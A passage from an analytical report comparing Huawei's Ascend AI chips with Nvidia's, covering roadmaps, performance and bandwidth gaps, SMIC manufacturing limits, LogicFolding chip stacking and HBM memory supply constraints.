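| Early 2026 | B300 and 950PR | 6.75 | 5 |
| End of 2026 | Rubin and 950DT | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| Early 2027 | Rubin and 960DT | 8.75 | 2.3 |
| Late 2027 | Rubin and 960PR | 4.4 | 9.2 |

A ratio of 17.5 fairly describes the months between the arrival of Rubin and that of the 960DT. It is a good forecast for all of 2027 only if Huawei misses its new date or Nvidia delivers the faster Rubin Ultra that year after all. Otherwise, about 9 is the better estimate for the newest chips for most of the year. The higher ratio will last longer for the many Chinese buyers still receiving 950s in 2027.

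### Huawei's faster roadmap

Wang Tao presented new dates for the Ascend chips at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026. The 2025 roadmap had a single Ascend 960, due in the fourth quarter of 2027, but Huawei has now split it in two, as it did with the 950. According to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, a write-up of the keynote (杨, 2026), the 960DT, for decode and training, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early. The 960PR, for prefill, should follow in the third quarter, one quarter early. Huawei also promised a new generation every year, with the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029.

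Most English-language coverage led with the dates. For example, *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reported that the next chip would arrive nine months early. The change in arithmetic speed matters at least as much. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) pointed out that the 960PR's 8 PFLOPS in FP4 is twice what the original roadmap led people to expect. Huawei also raised the 970's target from 8 to 14 PFLOPS.

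Huawei has not raised its 8-bit (FP8) performance targets. The target for both versions of the Ascend 960 is still the 2 PFLOPS that Huawei announced in 2025, and the target for the 970 has fallen from 4 PFLOPS to 3.6. Huawei is devoting more of each chip to 4-bit arithmetic, as Nvidia did with the B300.

How much the new roadmap changes the lag therefore depends on the number format. In FP4, the 960PR would come close to the B200's speed in the third quarter of 2027, less than three years after Nvidia shipped the B200. Under the old roadmap, Huawei would have reached that speed more than a year later, with the 970. The new 970 would trail the B300 by about three years, or less if Huawei ships it early in 2028.

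At FP8 precision, the 960DT would match the H100 in early 2027, more than four years after the H100 appeared. The 970 would still be 20% slower than the B200 in 2028. If it arrives late that year, as first planned, it will come four years after the B200.

Somala and Bye's estimate of around four years, which already allows for the revised roadmap, therefore fits the 8-bit figures better than the 4-bit ones. McGuire forecast in December 2025 that Huawei would have no chip with more speed or memory bandwidth than Nvidia's H200 until the last quarter of 2027. But if the new plan holds, Huawei will have the 960DT in the first quarter of that year, with twice the H200's bandwidth and about the same 8-bit speed.

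Wang said the 960DT would be "ready" (就绪) in the first quarter, according to 李's (2026) conference report, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. But a chip can be ready before customers can buy it in quantity. According to the same report, the first large systems with the 960 will go on sale in the second and third quarters of 2027, though 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, puts them in the third and fourth. For buyers who want complete systems, the gain over the old date of late 2027 may be much less than nine months.

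The schedule is also tight. The 950DT was due only in the last quarter of 2026, and Huawei plans to have a successor with twice the memory and 2.4 times the bandwidth ready within a few months of it. Peddie (2026) observed in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that some of the announced numbers still needed a datasheet to confirm them, and that Huawei had admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

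### Memory bandwidth and price

Huawei looks much closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in FP4 speed. The 950DT has 4 TB/s of bandwidth and the B300 has 8 TB/s, a twofold gap, while the gap in FP4 speed is nearly sevenfold. Nvidia's bandwidth has grown more slowly than its peak computing speed, so a company several years behind has less to make up in bandwidth. From the H100 to the B300, Nvidia raised peak speed 6.8-fold, partly by moving to FP4, but bandwidth only 2.4-fold.

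Nvidia's bandwidth advantage over the 950DT rises from 2 times to 5.5 times with Rubin, which has 22 TB/s. Huawei's 960DT, at 9.6 TB/s, would cut Rubin's advantage to 2.3 times. It would also exceed Blackwell's 8 TB/s, which would put Huawei just over two years behind Nvidia in bandwidth in early 2027. Huawei's roadmap lists 38.4 TB/s for the Ascend 980 in 2029, above Epoch AI's median estimate for Rubin Ultra.

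The Ascend 960DT's targets are the most ambitious on the roadmap. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is two generations behind the best, and the 950PR already uses slower memory because HBM was scarce. Even if the 960DT has excellent bandwidth, Huawei might not be able to make many of them.

Within Huawei's own range, too, fast arithmetic does not always come with high memory bandwidth. By late 2027 Huawei's fastest chip in FP4 will be the 960PR, with less than a quarter of Rubin's FP4 speed and a ninth of its memory bandwidth. The 960PR would be similar to the B200 for prefill but much slower for decode, because it has less than a third of the B200's bandwidth.

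Epoch AI notes that the 950PR is most like Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, a smaller product than the B300. Both the 950PR and the RTX Pro offer 2 PFLOPS in FP4 and 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so on paper Huawei's chip hardly trails Nvidia's. But Nvidia also sells the B300 for work that needs both speed and bandwidth, and Huawei has no comparable chip.

The gap narrows further when performance is measured per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the B300 delivers 0.34 trillion FP4 operations per second per dollar and the 950DT delivers 0.10, a ratio of 3.4, compared with nearly 7 per chip. Both chips provide 0.2 GB/s of bandwidth per dollar.

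The $20,000 price for the Ascend 950DT is a guess, as Epoch AI says, because no authoritative figure exists. The CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 older Ascend 910Cs, costs $8.2 million according to Lockwood, or about $21,000 per chip including the racks and the network. So $20,000 for the 950DT alone is plausible but could be somewhat high. At $15,000, the 950DT would offer a third more bandwidth per dollar than the B300, and at $30,000, a third less.

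The two companies' chips are also unlikely to stay tied on the price of bandwidth once Rubin is on sale. A Rubin chip would have to sell for about $110,000 to cost as much per TB/s as a 950DT at $20,000. The purchase price also leaves out electricity, and a buyer who needs several Ascends to replace one Nvidia chip must pay to house and connect them all.

Few buyers can choose between the B300 and an Ascend, because export controls keep the B300 out of China, where Huawei sells nearly all its Ascends. Malaysia has been evaluating the 910C for a national AI programme, but Lockwood reports that Huawei does not plan a full international expansion while demand at home is so high. A good price per unit of bandwidth makes Ascend more useful to Chinese firms that serve AI models, but it does not mean that Huawei could win their orders in open competition.

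### Announced chips and the chips on sale

The first 950PR product fell short of the roadmap. Huawei had announced 2 PFLOPS in FP4, but its technical paper lists two versions of the chip, with 1.78 and 1.56 PFLOPS, according to Lockwood. The slower one went into the Atlas 350, an accelerator card that Huawei put on sale on 20 March 2026. TrendForce also reports 1.56 PFLOPS for the card, 22% below the announced figure. The card's memory is also smaller and slower than announced, at 112 GB and 1.4 TB/s. Nvidia's B300 is 8.6 times as fast as this card in FP4, whereas it would have been 6.75 times as fast as the chip Huawei announced.

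The 950DT comes in three versions, which differ in how many of the die's processing cores are active. Chipmakers commonly sell dies with a few faulty cores switched off. Only the best version, with 36 active cores, reaches the full 2 PFLOPS. Buyers can also get the 950DT with 96 GB of memory instead of 144. If the typical 960DT falls short of its full speed by the same proportion as the Atlas 350 did, Rubin will be about 11 times as fast, rather than 8.75 times.

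Huawei says the Atlas 350 is 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. The H20 is a weak comparison because Nvidia reduced its performance to comply with US export rules. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to McGuire's figures.

Release dates are also ambiguous. The Atlas 350 went on sale in the first quarter of 2026, as Huawei had promised for the 950PR, and Epoch AI says the chip was in mass production by then. But in late March, two insiders cited by RTHK (2026) expected mass production to begin in April and full shipments only in the second half of the year. Measuring the lag by launch date rather than volume deliveries makes it about half a year shorter. Nvidia's chips also take time to reach customers in quantity, so the fairest comparison uses the same milestone for both companies.

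Specifications also don't show whether a model still gives good answers at the advertised speed. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so a chip needs extra scaling information to use FP4 without losing too much accuracy. The 960DT supports both a shared industry format, MXFP4, and Huawei's own HiF4, while Nvidia promotes its own format. Two chips with equal FP4 speeds may therefore need different amounts of 8-bit or 16-bit work to produce equally good results. This matters more now that most of Huawei's improvement comes from its 4-bit targets.

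A chip's peak speed doesn't measure how fast programs will actually run on it. The Ascend 910C's rated 16-bit speed is about 80% of the H100's, but researchers at DeepSeek found that it performed only 60% as well, according to McGuire.

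## Manufacturing process, yield and chip stacking

Huawei plans for the Ascend 970 to do 8-bit arithmetic 3.6 times as fast as the Ascend 950. Smaller transistors will provide little of that gain. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does, and Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only about 20% more. So Huawei will have to get most of the improvement by putting more silicon in each chip or doing more arithmetic with the same silicon.

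### Printing fine lines without EUV

A lithography machine projects a pattern through a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, while the DUV machines that SMIC relies on use 193 nm light. In one exposure, a DUV machine can print parallel lines about 80 nm apart at best, measured from centre to centre. The finest wires in N+3, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, are 32.5 nm apart.

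SMIC makes up the difference with multipatterning. The factory first prints ridges at a wide spacing and coats them with a thin film. It then etches the film away except on the two sides of each ridge, and removes the ridges. This leaves two thin walls in place of each ridge, doubling the number of lines, and the factory uses the walls as a template to etch the layer below. This process, called double patterning, can bring the spacing down to about 40 nm. Repeating it with the walls as the new ridges gives quadruple patterning.

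Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* reports that the chip's finest wires appear to need quadruple patterning and the next two layers of wiring double patterning. On N6, a comparable TSMC process that uses some EUV, the same layers need double patterning at most.

Multipatterning slows production and lowers yield. By itself it produces only long parallel lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut them into useful pieces. If a layer takes three exposures instead of one, each lithography machine finishes a third as many of those layers in a day. Every exposure must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and every added step can leave a defect. If a process had 100 extra steps and each ruined one die in a thousand, about 10% of the dies would be lost.

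China's lack of EUV lithography makes each advance in chipmaking more expensive but does not set a fixed limit on how advanced its chips can be. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that China can still import an older ASML machine, the NXT:1980, which can make 7 nm-class logic. It could probably make more advanced chips too if someone subsidised production despite the low output and poor yield.

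### SMIC's and TSMC's processes

Epoch AI puts SMIC's N+3 process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²) and N3P, the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin, at 224. The SMIC figure has good physical evidence behind it. Ahmad and Wagner calculated 113.4 from the dimensions of the Kirin 9030's circuits, slightly more than the 107.7 they give for TSMC's N6. Epoch AI's figure probably comes from theirs, so the two are not independent. But TechInsights, a rival teardown firm, had already reached a compatible result. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the same process in the chip and judged it significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

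| Process | Density (MTr/mm²) | AI chips likely to use it |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | Ascend 950 and 960 |
| SMIC N+4 | about 137 | Ascend 970 (2028) |
| SMIC N+5 | about 164 | none named |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Nvidia Rubin (2026) |
| TSMC A16 | over 250 | Nvidia Feynman (2028) |

TSMC plans to follow its 1.6 nm-class A16 process with the 1.4 nm-class A14 by 2029. Epoch AI expects TSMC's lead in density to stay roughly twofold throughout.

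The N+4 and N+5 densities are Ahmad and Wagner's projections, not SMIC's announcements. They think that to reach N+4, SMIC would have to shrink the height of its basic circuit cells from 228 to 198 nm, which would require quadruple patterning for at least one more layer of wiring. They consider each change plausible, but expect the step to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the previous one. N+5 would probably require SMIC to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer.

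N+4 would be about as dense as TSMC's N5. TSMC made Huawei's own phone chips on N5 in 2020, until US controls stopped it, so in 2028 SMIC would offer Huawei roughly the density that TSMC offered it eight years earlier. The lag in finished AI chips is shorter, partly because Nvidia does not move to each new TSMC process as soon as it is available. N+5, if it arrived before 2030, would be denser than N5 and would pass the 5 nm limit that Epoch AI expects to last for the rest of the decade.

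Single dimensions can be a misleading measure of SMIC's progress. N+3 has 38% fewer transistors per unit of area than the densest version of Intel's 18A process, by Ahmad and Wagner's figures. Its finest wires, however, are about 10% closer together than those in Intel's newest processors, which use 18A. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* wrongly turns this into a claim that Huawei's chip has 10% more transistors per unit of area.

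Density also doesn't measure energy efficiency. The Kirin 9030's fastest processor core draws 4.5 W, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 W. Some of that difference comes from Apple's better core design, but newer processes also let transistors run at lower voltage. Efficiency matters for AI chips because power and cooling limit how fast they can run.

### Die size and yield

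A simple formula, which assumes that defects fall on a wafer at random, shows how quickly yield drops as dies grow:

yield = *e*^(−*A* × *D*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI works an example with the Kirin 9020, a phone chip of 137 mm². If 70% of those dies work, there are about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work.

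The 70% is an assumption. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues called SMIC's 7 nm-class yields poor in 2025, but neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yield figures. The table shows how much the answer changes if SMIC's yields are higher.

| Phone die, 137 mm² | Ascend 950 die, 400 mm² | Ascend 910C die, 665 mm² | Very large die, 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| 80% | 52% | 34% | 27% |
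| 90% | 74% | 60% | 54% |

This is probably why Huawei shrank the dies. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, while the 950, which depends more on SMIC, has two of about 400 mm². Ignoring waste at the wafer's edge, a wafer yields 3.3 times as many working pairs of the smaller dies as of the larger ones on the 70% assumption, and still twice as many on the 90% assumption. But each chip has 40% less logic silicon, which helps explain why the 950 is slower than the 910C in 16-bit arithmetic.

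Actual yields of usable large dies should be somewhat better than the formula's estimates in the table, because real defects tend to cluster and so spoil fewer dies than the same number spread evenly. Huawei can also sell a die with a few bad cores switched off, as it does with the 950DT. Large dies will still have lower yields than small ones.

### Larger packages

Density would account for a factor of about 1.2 in the 970's planned 3.6-fold gain in 8-bit speed. The remaining factor of three must come from more silicon, higher clock speeds or better circuits. If Huawei used only more silicon, it would need about 2,400 mm² of logic in each package, or six dies the size of the 950's. For this reason, Epoch AI calls the plan "largely a packaging roadmap".

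Splitting the logic across six small dies avoids the yield problem of one huge die, but it moves some of the risk to assembly. If each logic die or memory stack is attached successfully 99% of the time, a 950DT, with two logic dies and four memory stacks, would be assembled successfully 94% of the time. For a package with six logic dies and eight stacks, the rate would fall to 87%. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of 910C packages succeed, so the real odds may be worse than in this example.

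Huawei has capable packaging partners in Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, which foreign chip companies have used for decades. But Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. TSMC's largest packages are due to grow from 5.5 times the maximum area of a single exposure in 2026 to 14 times, or nearly 12,000 mm², in 2028. Nvidia can fill that space with dies twice as dense as Huawei's.

### How LogicFolding works

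Huawei's semiconductor chief, He Tingbo, said in a speech that geometric scaling "plateaued for us six years ago", according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era*. He Tingbo's *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026) proposes cutting the time that signals spend travelling instead, and names this goal after τ (tau), the engineers' symbol for a circuit's delay. In LogicFolding, the part of the plan that changes the silicon, Huawei splits one chip's circuits across two dies and bonds the dies face to face, so that some signals travel a short distance vertically instead of a long way across the die.

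Ordinary stacks, such as HBM, connect their layers with tiny solder bumps, but these are still too large and too far apart for splitting a fast circuit between layers. In hybrid bonding, the factory polishes both surfaces extremely flat, lines up their copper pads and fuses the pads directly, without solder. This allows far more connections in the same area.

The first mass-produced example is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei unveiled in a folding phone on 7 September 2026, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). Its two dies measure about 121 mm² each, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), which cites photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights. Huawei says the chip has more than 50 million bonds, of which just over 5 million carry signals, according to 凤凰网's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026). That total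 is plausible, because a grid covering the whole die at the 1.5-micrometre spacing TechSoda reports would have about 54 million bonds.

It is less clear how much logic Huawei has actually stacked. The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) reports that the channel found most of the computing circuits on the upper die, and cache (small, fast memory) and input and output circuits on the lower one. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) also describes the lower die as mostly cache and input and output.

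AMD already sells processors with cache on a separate bonded die. Huawei's chip splits each major block across both dies and connects the dies much more densely. In the fastest core, for example, the caches sit directly under the circuits that read from them. But most of the arithmetic circuits are still on one layer. Cache runs cooler than arithmetic circuits and is easier to repair with spare cells, so this chip is only limited evidence that Huawei could stack two layers of the hot, dense arithmetic circuits that fill an Ascend.

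### The claimed gains and how Huawei measured them

Huawei says the folded chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 54% more than the 155 million in its flat predecessor. For this figure, Huawei counts the transistors on both dies but the area of only one. Counting the area of both, the density is 119 million, so each transistor takes 30% more silicon than before. One reason may be that the lower die seems to come from SMIC's older N+2 process, although longform.social, a blog that summarises Huawei's paper, says both dies use N+3. About 80,000 vertical connections, which carry power and signals up through the lower die, also take up about 8% of its usable area.

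Huawei also counts transistors more generously than SemiAnalysis does. It gives the Kirin 9030 a density of 155, where Ahmad and Wagner calculated 113. They convert Huawei's 2030 target of 292 to 215 on their own scale, slightly below the density of the N3P process that Nvidia is using in 2026. This makes Epoch AI look too optimistic in writing that folding could let Huawei keep pace with the flat density of TSMC's best processes through 2030. The same conversion lowers Huawei's headline target for 2031, a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process, from 400 to 295. AMD's MI450X, a 2026 AI chip that stacks two TSMC dies, would have a density of 460 by the same method.

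The energy savings also depend on the test conditions. Huawei reports 41% lower power for the main processor cores and a 13% higher top clock speed, but the new chip doesn't achieve both at once. Huawei measured the power saving with the new chip at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts and the old one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts, and called their performance equal. The new chip needs the full 1.1 volts to reach the higher clock speed.

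A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. The change in settings alone would therefore cut power by 39%:

(2.5 ÷ 2.75) × (0.9 ÷ 1.1)² ≈ 0.61

So nearly all the saving comes from running the chip more slowly at a lower voltage. Folding may help make this possible, because shorter wires can let a chip do the same work at the lower speed and voltage. But a customer who runs the chip at its highest speed does not get the full 41% saving.

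Huawei's other efficiency figures are hard to interpret. In September, Li (2026) reported in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* that the chip's AI processor used 66% less power. In November, 凤凰网 reported from Huawei's official data that the AI processor's energy *efficiency* had risen by 66%. Using 66% less power for the same work would nearly triple efficiency, so the two figures conflict unless they come from different tests.

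The research firm Bernstein called the chip an underestimated breakthrough and estimated that it cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three, according to IT之家. Bernstein also said Huawei must keep solving yield and heat problems in mass production.

### From a phone chip to an Ascend

Huawei uses a wafer-to-wafer method, bonding two whole wafers before testing, so a stack works only if both dies are good. In Epoch AI's example, that gives a yield of 49% for a pair of phone dies (0.7 × 0.7) and between 1% and 2% for a pair of 800 mm² dies, before counting any bonding failures. Huawei reportedly claimed in its paper that yield is close to 100% with spare connections, but this seems to refer to the bonds, and good bonds cannot fix a die that is faulty for other reasons. So far Huawei has put the chip only in its most expensive phones, which some observers take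 to mean that yields are still low. The choice may equally be marketing, and the company says more models will follow.

Huawei could avoid most of the penalty with die-to-wafer bonding, which involves cutting up one wafer, testing the dies and bonding only the good ones. Sources disagree on whether it can buy the machines. B.W. Yang, a professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University quoted by TechSoda, says die-to-wafer equipment is under strict US, Dutch and Japanese controls and that Huawei chose wafer-to-wafer bonding for that reason. Epoch AI lists both kinds of bonder as uncontrolled. Sales figures give some support to Epoch AI's listing. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of die-to-wafer bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter, though Besi also sells other machines.

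The supply of other equipment is less in doubt. China can import wafer-to-wafer bonders from Austria's EV Group, as well as machines that align, polish and inspect the wafers. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026. But US controls cover the machines that fill the vertical connections with copper and some of the machines that etch them. Those connections matter more with three or more layers, so the controls should hinder the later stages of Huawei's plan more than the present one. Design software is another gap, because folding needs programs that can lay out a circuit in several layers. Peking University researchers have so far announced a prototype.

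Heat is a harder problem. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 W, or less than 0.1 W per square millimetre of a die this size. An AI chip that drew 400 W through 800 mm² of logic would produce 0.5 W per square millimetre, and stacking its two dies would double that to 1 W. Heat from the die farther from the cooler would have to pass through the other die, and one die would have to draw its current through the other.

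He Tingbo answered this objection in a September 2026 paper, *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, arguing that moving data uses more of a chip's energy than computing with it, so shorter wires mean less heat. Huawei's temperature measurements support this for the Kirin at equal performance. However, data-centre operators would want to use the energy savings to gain speed, and they run their chips near full power for months.

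Stacking logic also makes it harder to supply the chip with data. The connections to memory run along the edges of the logic die. Doubling the die's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles the length of its edges, so computing power grows faster than the connections that feed it. A second layer of logic adds computing power without adding any edge. Huawei's eventual answer is to bond memory directly above or below the logic, so that data can pass through the whole face of the die. That requires suitable memory as well as reliable bonding.

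Huawei's late date for its first folded Ascend therefore makes sense. The chip will be the Ascend 990, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Until then Huawei will practise on phone chips, which are small, run cool and sell in the tens of millions. 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？* reports that the next folded Kirin, for 2027, has met expectations in tests so far. After the jump in density in 2026, Huawei plans increases of only about 5% a year until 2030, probably because engineers will move a little more of the chip into the second layer each time.

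### Nvidia's stacked Feynman

Nvidia's Feynman, due in 2028, will reportedly stack dies from TSMC's A16 process. Two full layers of A16 would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, compared with 137 million for the Ascend 970's single layer of N+4. Stacking would widen Nvidia's density advantage from about twofold to nearly fourfold.

For its figure, Epoch AI assumes that both layers use A16 and are full of logic. Nvidia could follow AMD and make the lower die on an older process, or fill it with cache, and either choice would narrow the gap. Nvidia also has to remove the heat, and it could be late, as it reportedly has been with the denser Rubin Ultra racks. But it starts from an easier position than Huawei, because TSMC's yields on large dies are better and AMD has already used TSMC's stacking in AI chips, mostly to put cache and connections under the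 computing dies.

Both companies may be stacking chips by 2030. If the Ascend 990 reached the density that Huawei plans for its phone chip that year, about 215 on Ahmad and Wagner's scale, Nvidia's Feynman would still be more than twice as dense. Folding would then have brought Huawei back to roughly the disadvantage it had before either company began stacking.

### Could stacking or Chinese EUV end the lag sooner?

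The optimistic case starts from Huawei's and SMIC's record. SMIC, which lacks EUV, has matched the density of a TSMC process that uses it. Huawei began selling a folded chip in the year it had promised and has already brought one Ascend generation forward. According to Downing, Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm, one of the largest designers of phone chips, would license the patents behind LogicFolding. This suggests that the idea has value even for companies with access to TSMC. Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan argues, according to The Straits Times, that the "effective gap" is already narrowing through packaging, multi-die chips and better systems.

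Huawei could also avoid the worst of the yield problem by stacking dies smaller than 800 mm². On the 70% assumption, about 53% of untested pairs of Kirin-sized dies would work, and a package could hold several stacks side by side. Small stacks could plausibly bring a folded Ascend forward by a year or two, although they would need more complicated packages and would not solve the heat problem.

If Huawei folded the Ascend 970 in 2028, two years early, two complete layers of N+4 would give about 275 million transistors per square millimetre, or about 210 million with the 54% gain that the Kirin achieved. Nvidia's Feynman, at 500 million, would be 1.8 to 2.4 times as dense. The two would be close only if Nvidia shipped Feynman as a single layer of A16, at about 250 million, instead of stacking it. Even then, the Ascend's transistors would use more energy per operation, so similar density would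 not make the chips equally fast.

Folding is also less useful for AI chips than one would expect from the density figures. Huawei can already put two dies side by side in a package, where they hold as many transistors as they would in a stack and are easier to cool. Stacking them saves space and shortens some wires, but it does not reduce the amount of silicon SMIC must make.

A Chinese EUV machine would address the underlying weakness, but not this decade if Epoch AI's forecast is right. ASML delivered its first EUV research machines in 2006, and TSMC began volume production with EUV thirteen years later, in 2019. China should need less time, since its engineers know the technology works and have a finished design to study. Even so, a machine that can print a test pattern still needs much more development before it can expose thousands of wafers a week.

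SMIC would then have to develop new processes that use EUV. Its N+3 process is already slightly denser than TSMC's N6, so EUV might at first reduce the number of steps and improve yield, with little gain in density. TSMC took more than three years to go from its first EUV process to its first 3 nm process. If SMIC began using EUV in volume in 2031 and moved at the same pace, it would reach the 3 nm class, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, in about 2034. If the EUV breakthrough came a few years earlier than Epoch AI forecasts, that date could move close to 2030, but TSMC plans to be making 1.4 nm-class chips by 2029.

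## Memory supply and the number of chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. Huawei could sell more, but it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to build them. Analysts therefore estimate its output mainly by adding up the HBM it can get from each source and dividing the total by the amount in each chip.

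### From memory wafers to finished chips

For Chinese HBM, the calculation begins with wafer starts, the number of silicon wafers that a factory begins to process each month. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafer starts a month to HBM at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI uses these figures and converts them into finished chips roughly as follows:

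chips = wafers × working dies per wafer ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield × Huawei's share

Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's HBM3 dies work and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly, so about a quarter of the dies end up in a usable stack. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and must meet stricter requirements, and stacks can crack or warp during assembly. For HBM3E, the next generation, two people familiar with CXMT's plans put the yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

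Suppose a wafer has room for 500 memory dies. At Wang and colleagues' yields, 175 of them work, which is enough for about 22 stacks of eight, and 15 of those stacks work. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950DTs that Huawei ships in 2026 to have 96 GB of memory in four such stacks. One wafer therefore supplies enough memory for fewer than four chips, or about three if packaging succeeds 80% of the time.

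Timing reduces the total further. CXMT should reach 30,000 wafers a month only in December 2026, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Epoch AI says allowing for the gradual increase in production and the five-month delay cuts its 2026 estimate to a quarter. A full year at 30,000 a month would be 360,000 wafers, so the corrected figure equals about 90,000, enough for some 275,000 chips in the example.

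Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, and that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT. That would be enough memory for about 234,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. The 500 dies per wafer is a round assumption, so the match shows only that the published figures are consistent with one another.

### The 25-fold and 200-fold gaps

Chips with Chinese HBM are a small part of Huawei's expected output in 2026. Epoch AI builds its total from four supplies of memory:

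| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Cheaper memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in the same year, about 26 times Huawei's output, which Epoch rounds to 25 times. At the top of Epoch's uncertainty range, Huawei would produce 6% as much as Nvidia, a 17-fold gap.

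Epoch AI also gives a gap of nearly 200-fold, which counts only the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. Those chips provide about 120,000 H100e, and they are all Huawei could ship if it had no foreign memory and no cheaper substitute for HBM. The 25-fold gap is based on an estimate of what Huawei will actually ship in 2026.

A fairer measure of Huawei's self-sufficiency would include the 950PR, since Chinese factories can supply its memory. The 950PR and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM total 990,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100e. Nvidia's output is 46 times as large.

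The gaps are smaller when measured by memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia is 71 times ahead of the chips with Chinese HBM, and the same method applied to all 1.5 million chips puts Nvidia about 18 times ahead.

Epoch AI took half of its 1.5 million total, the 750,000 950PRs, from a press report of Huawei's plans rather than calculating it from memory supply. It notes that the total closely matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but this is weak confirmation because both figures depend on what Huawei hopes to make.

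### Why analysts think memory is the tightest limit

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC could make far more Ascend logic dies than Huawei could supply with memory. They estimated SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and more advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates conservative.

The arithmetic supports them. Even if SMIC made every logic die in Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips, it would need only about 11,000 wafers a month. That assumes yields of just 35% for the 950's dies and 18% for the 910C's larger dies, and that 80% of packages succeed. At yields of 74% and 60%, it would need about 4,000 wafers a month.

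SMIC may not be able to spare those wafers, because its factories are nearly full and it also makes phone chips and AI chips for other companies. McGuire also suggests that TSMC may have made most or even all of the dies in the 910B and 910C. This is possible, because TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. The older 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two, so those shipments would have used roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million dies, including losses in packaging. Ascend output up to 2025 therefore doesn't prove that SMIC can make large AI dies in quantity. The 950PR is better evidence, since Huawei had it in mass production early in 2026.

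China's negotiators seem to agree that memory is the main problem. Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

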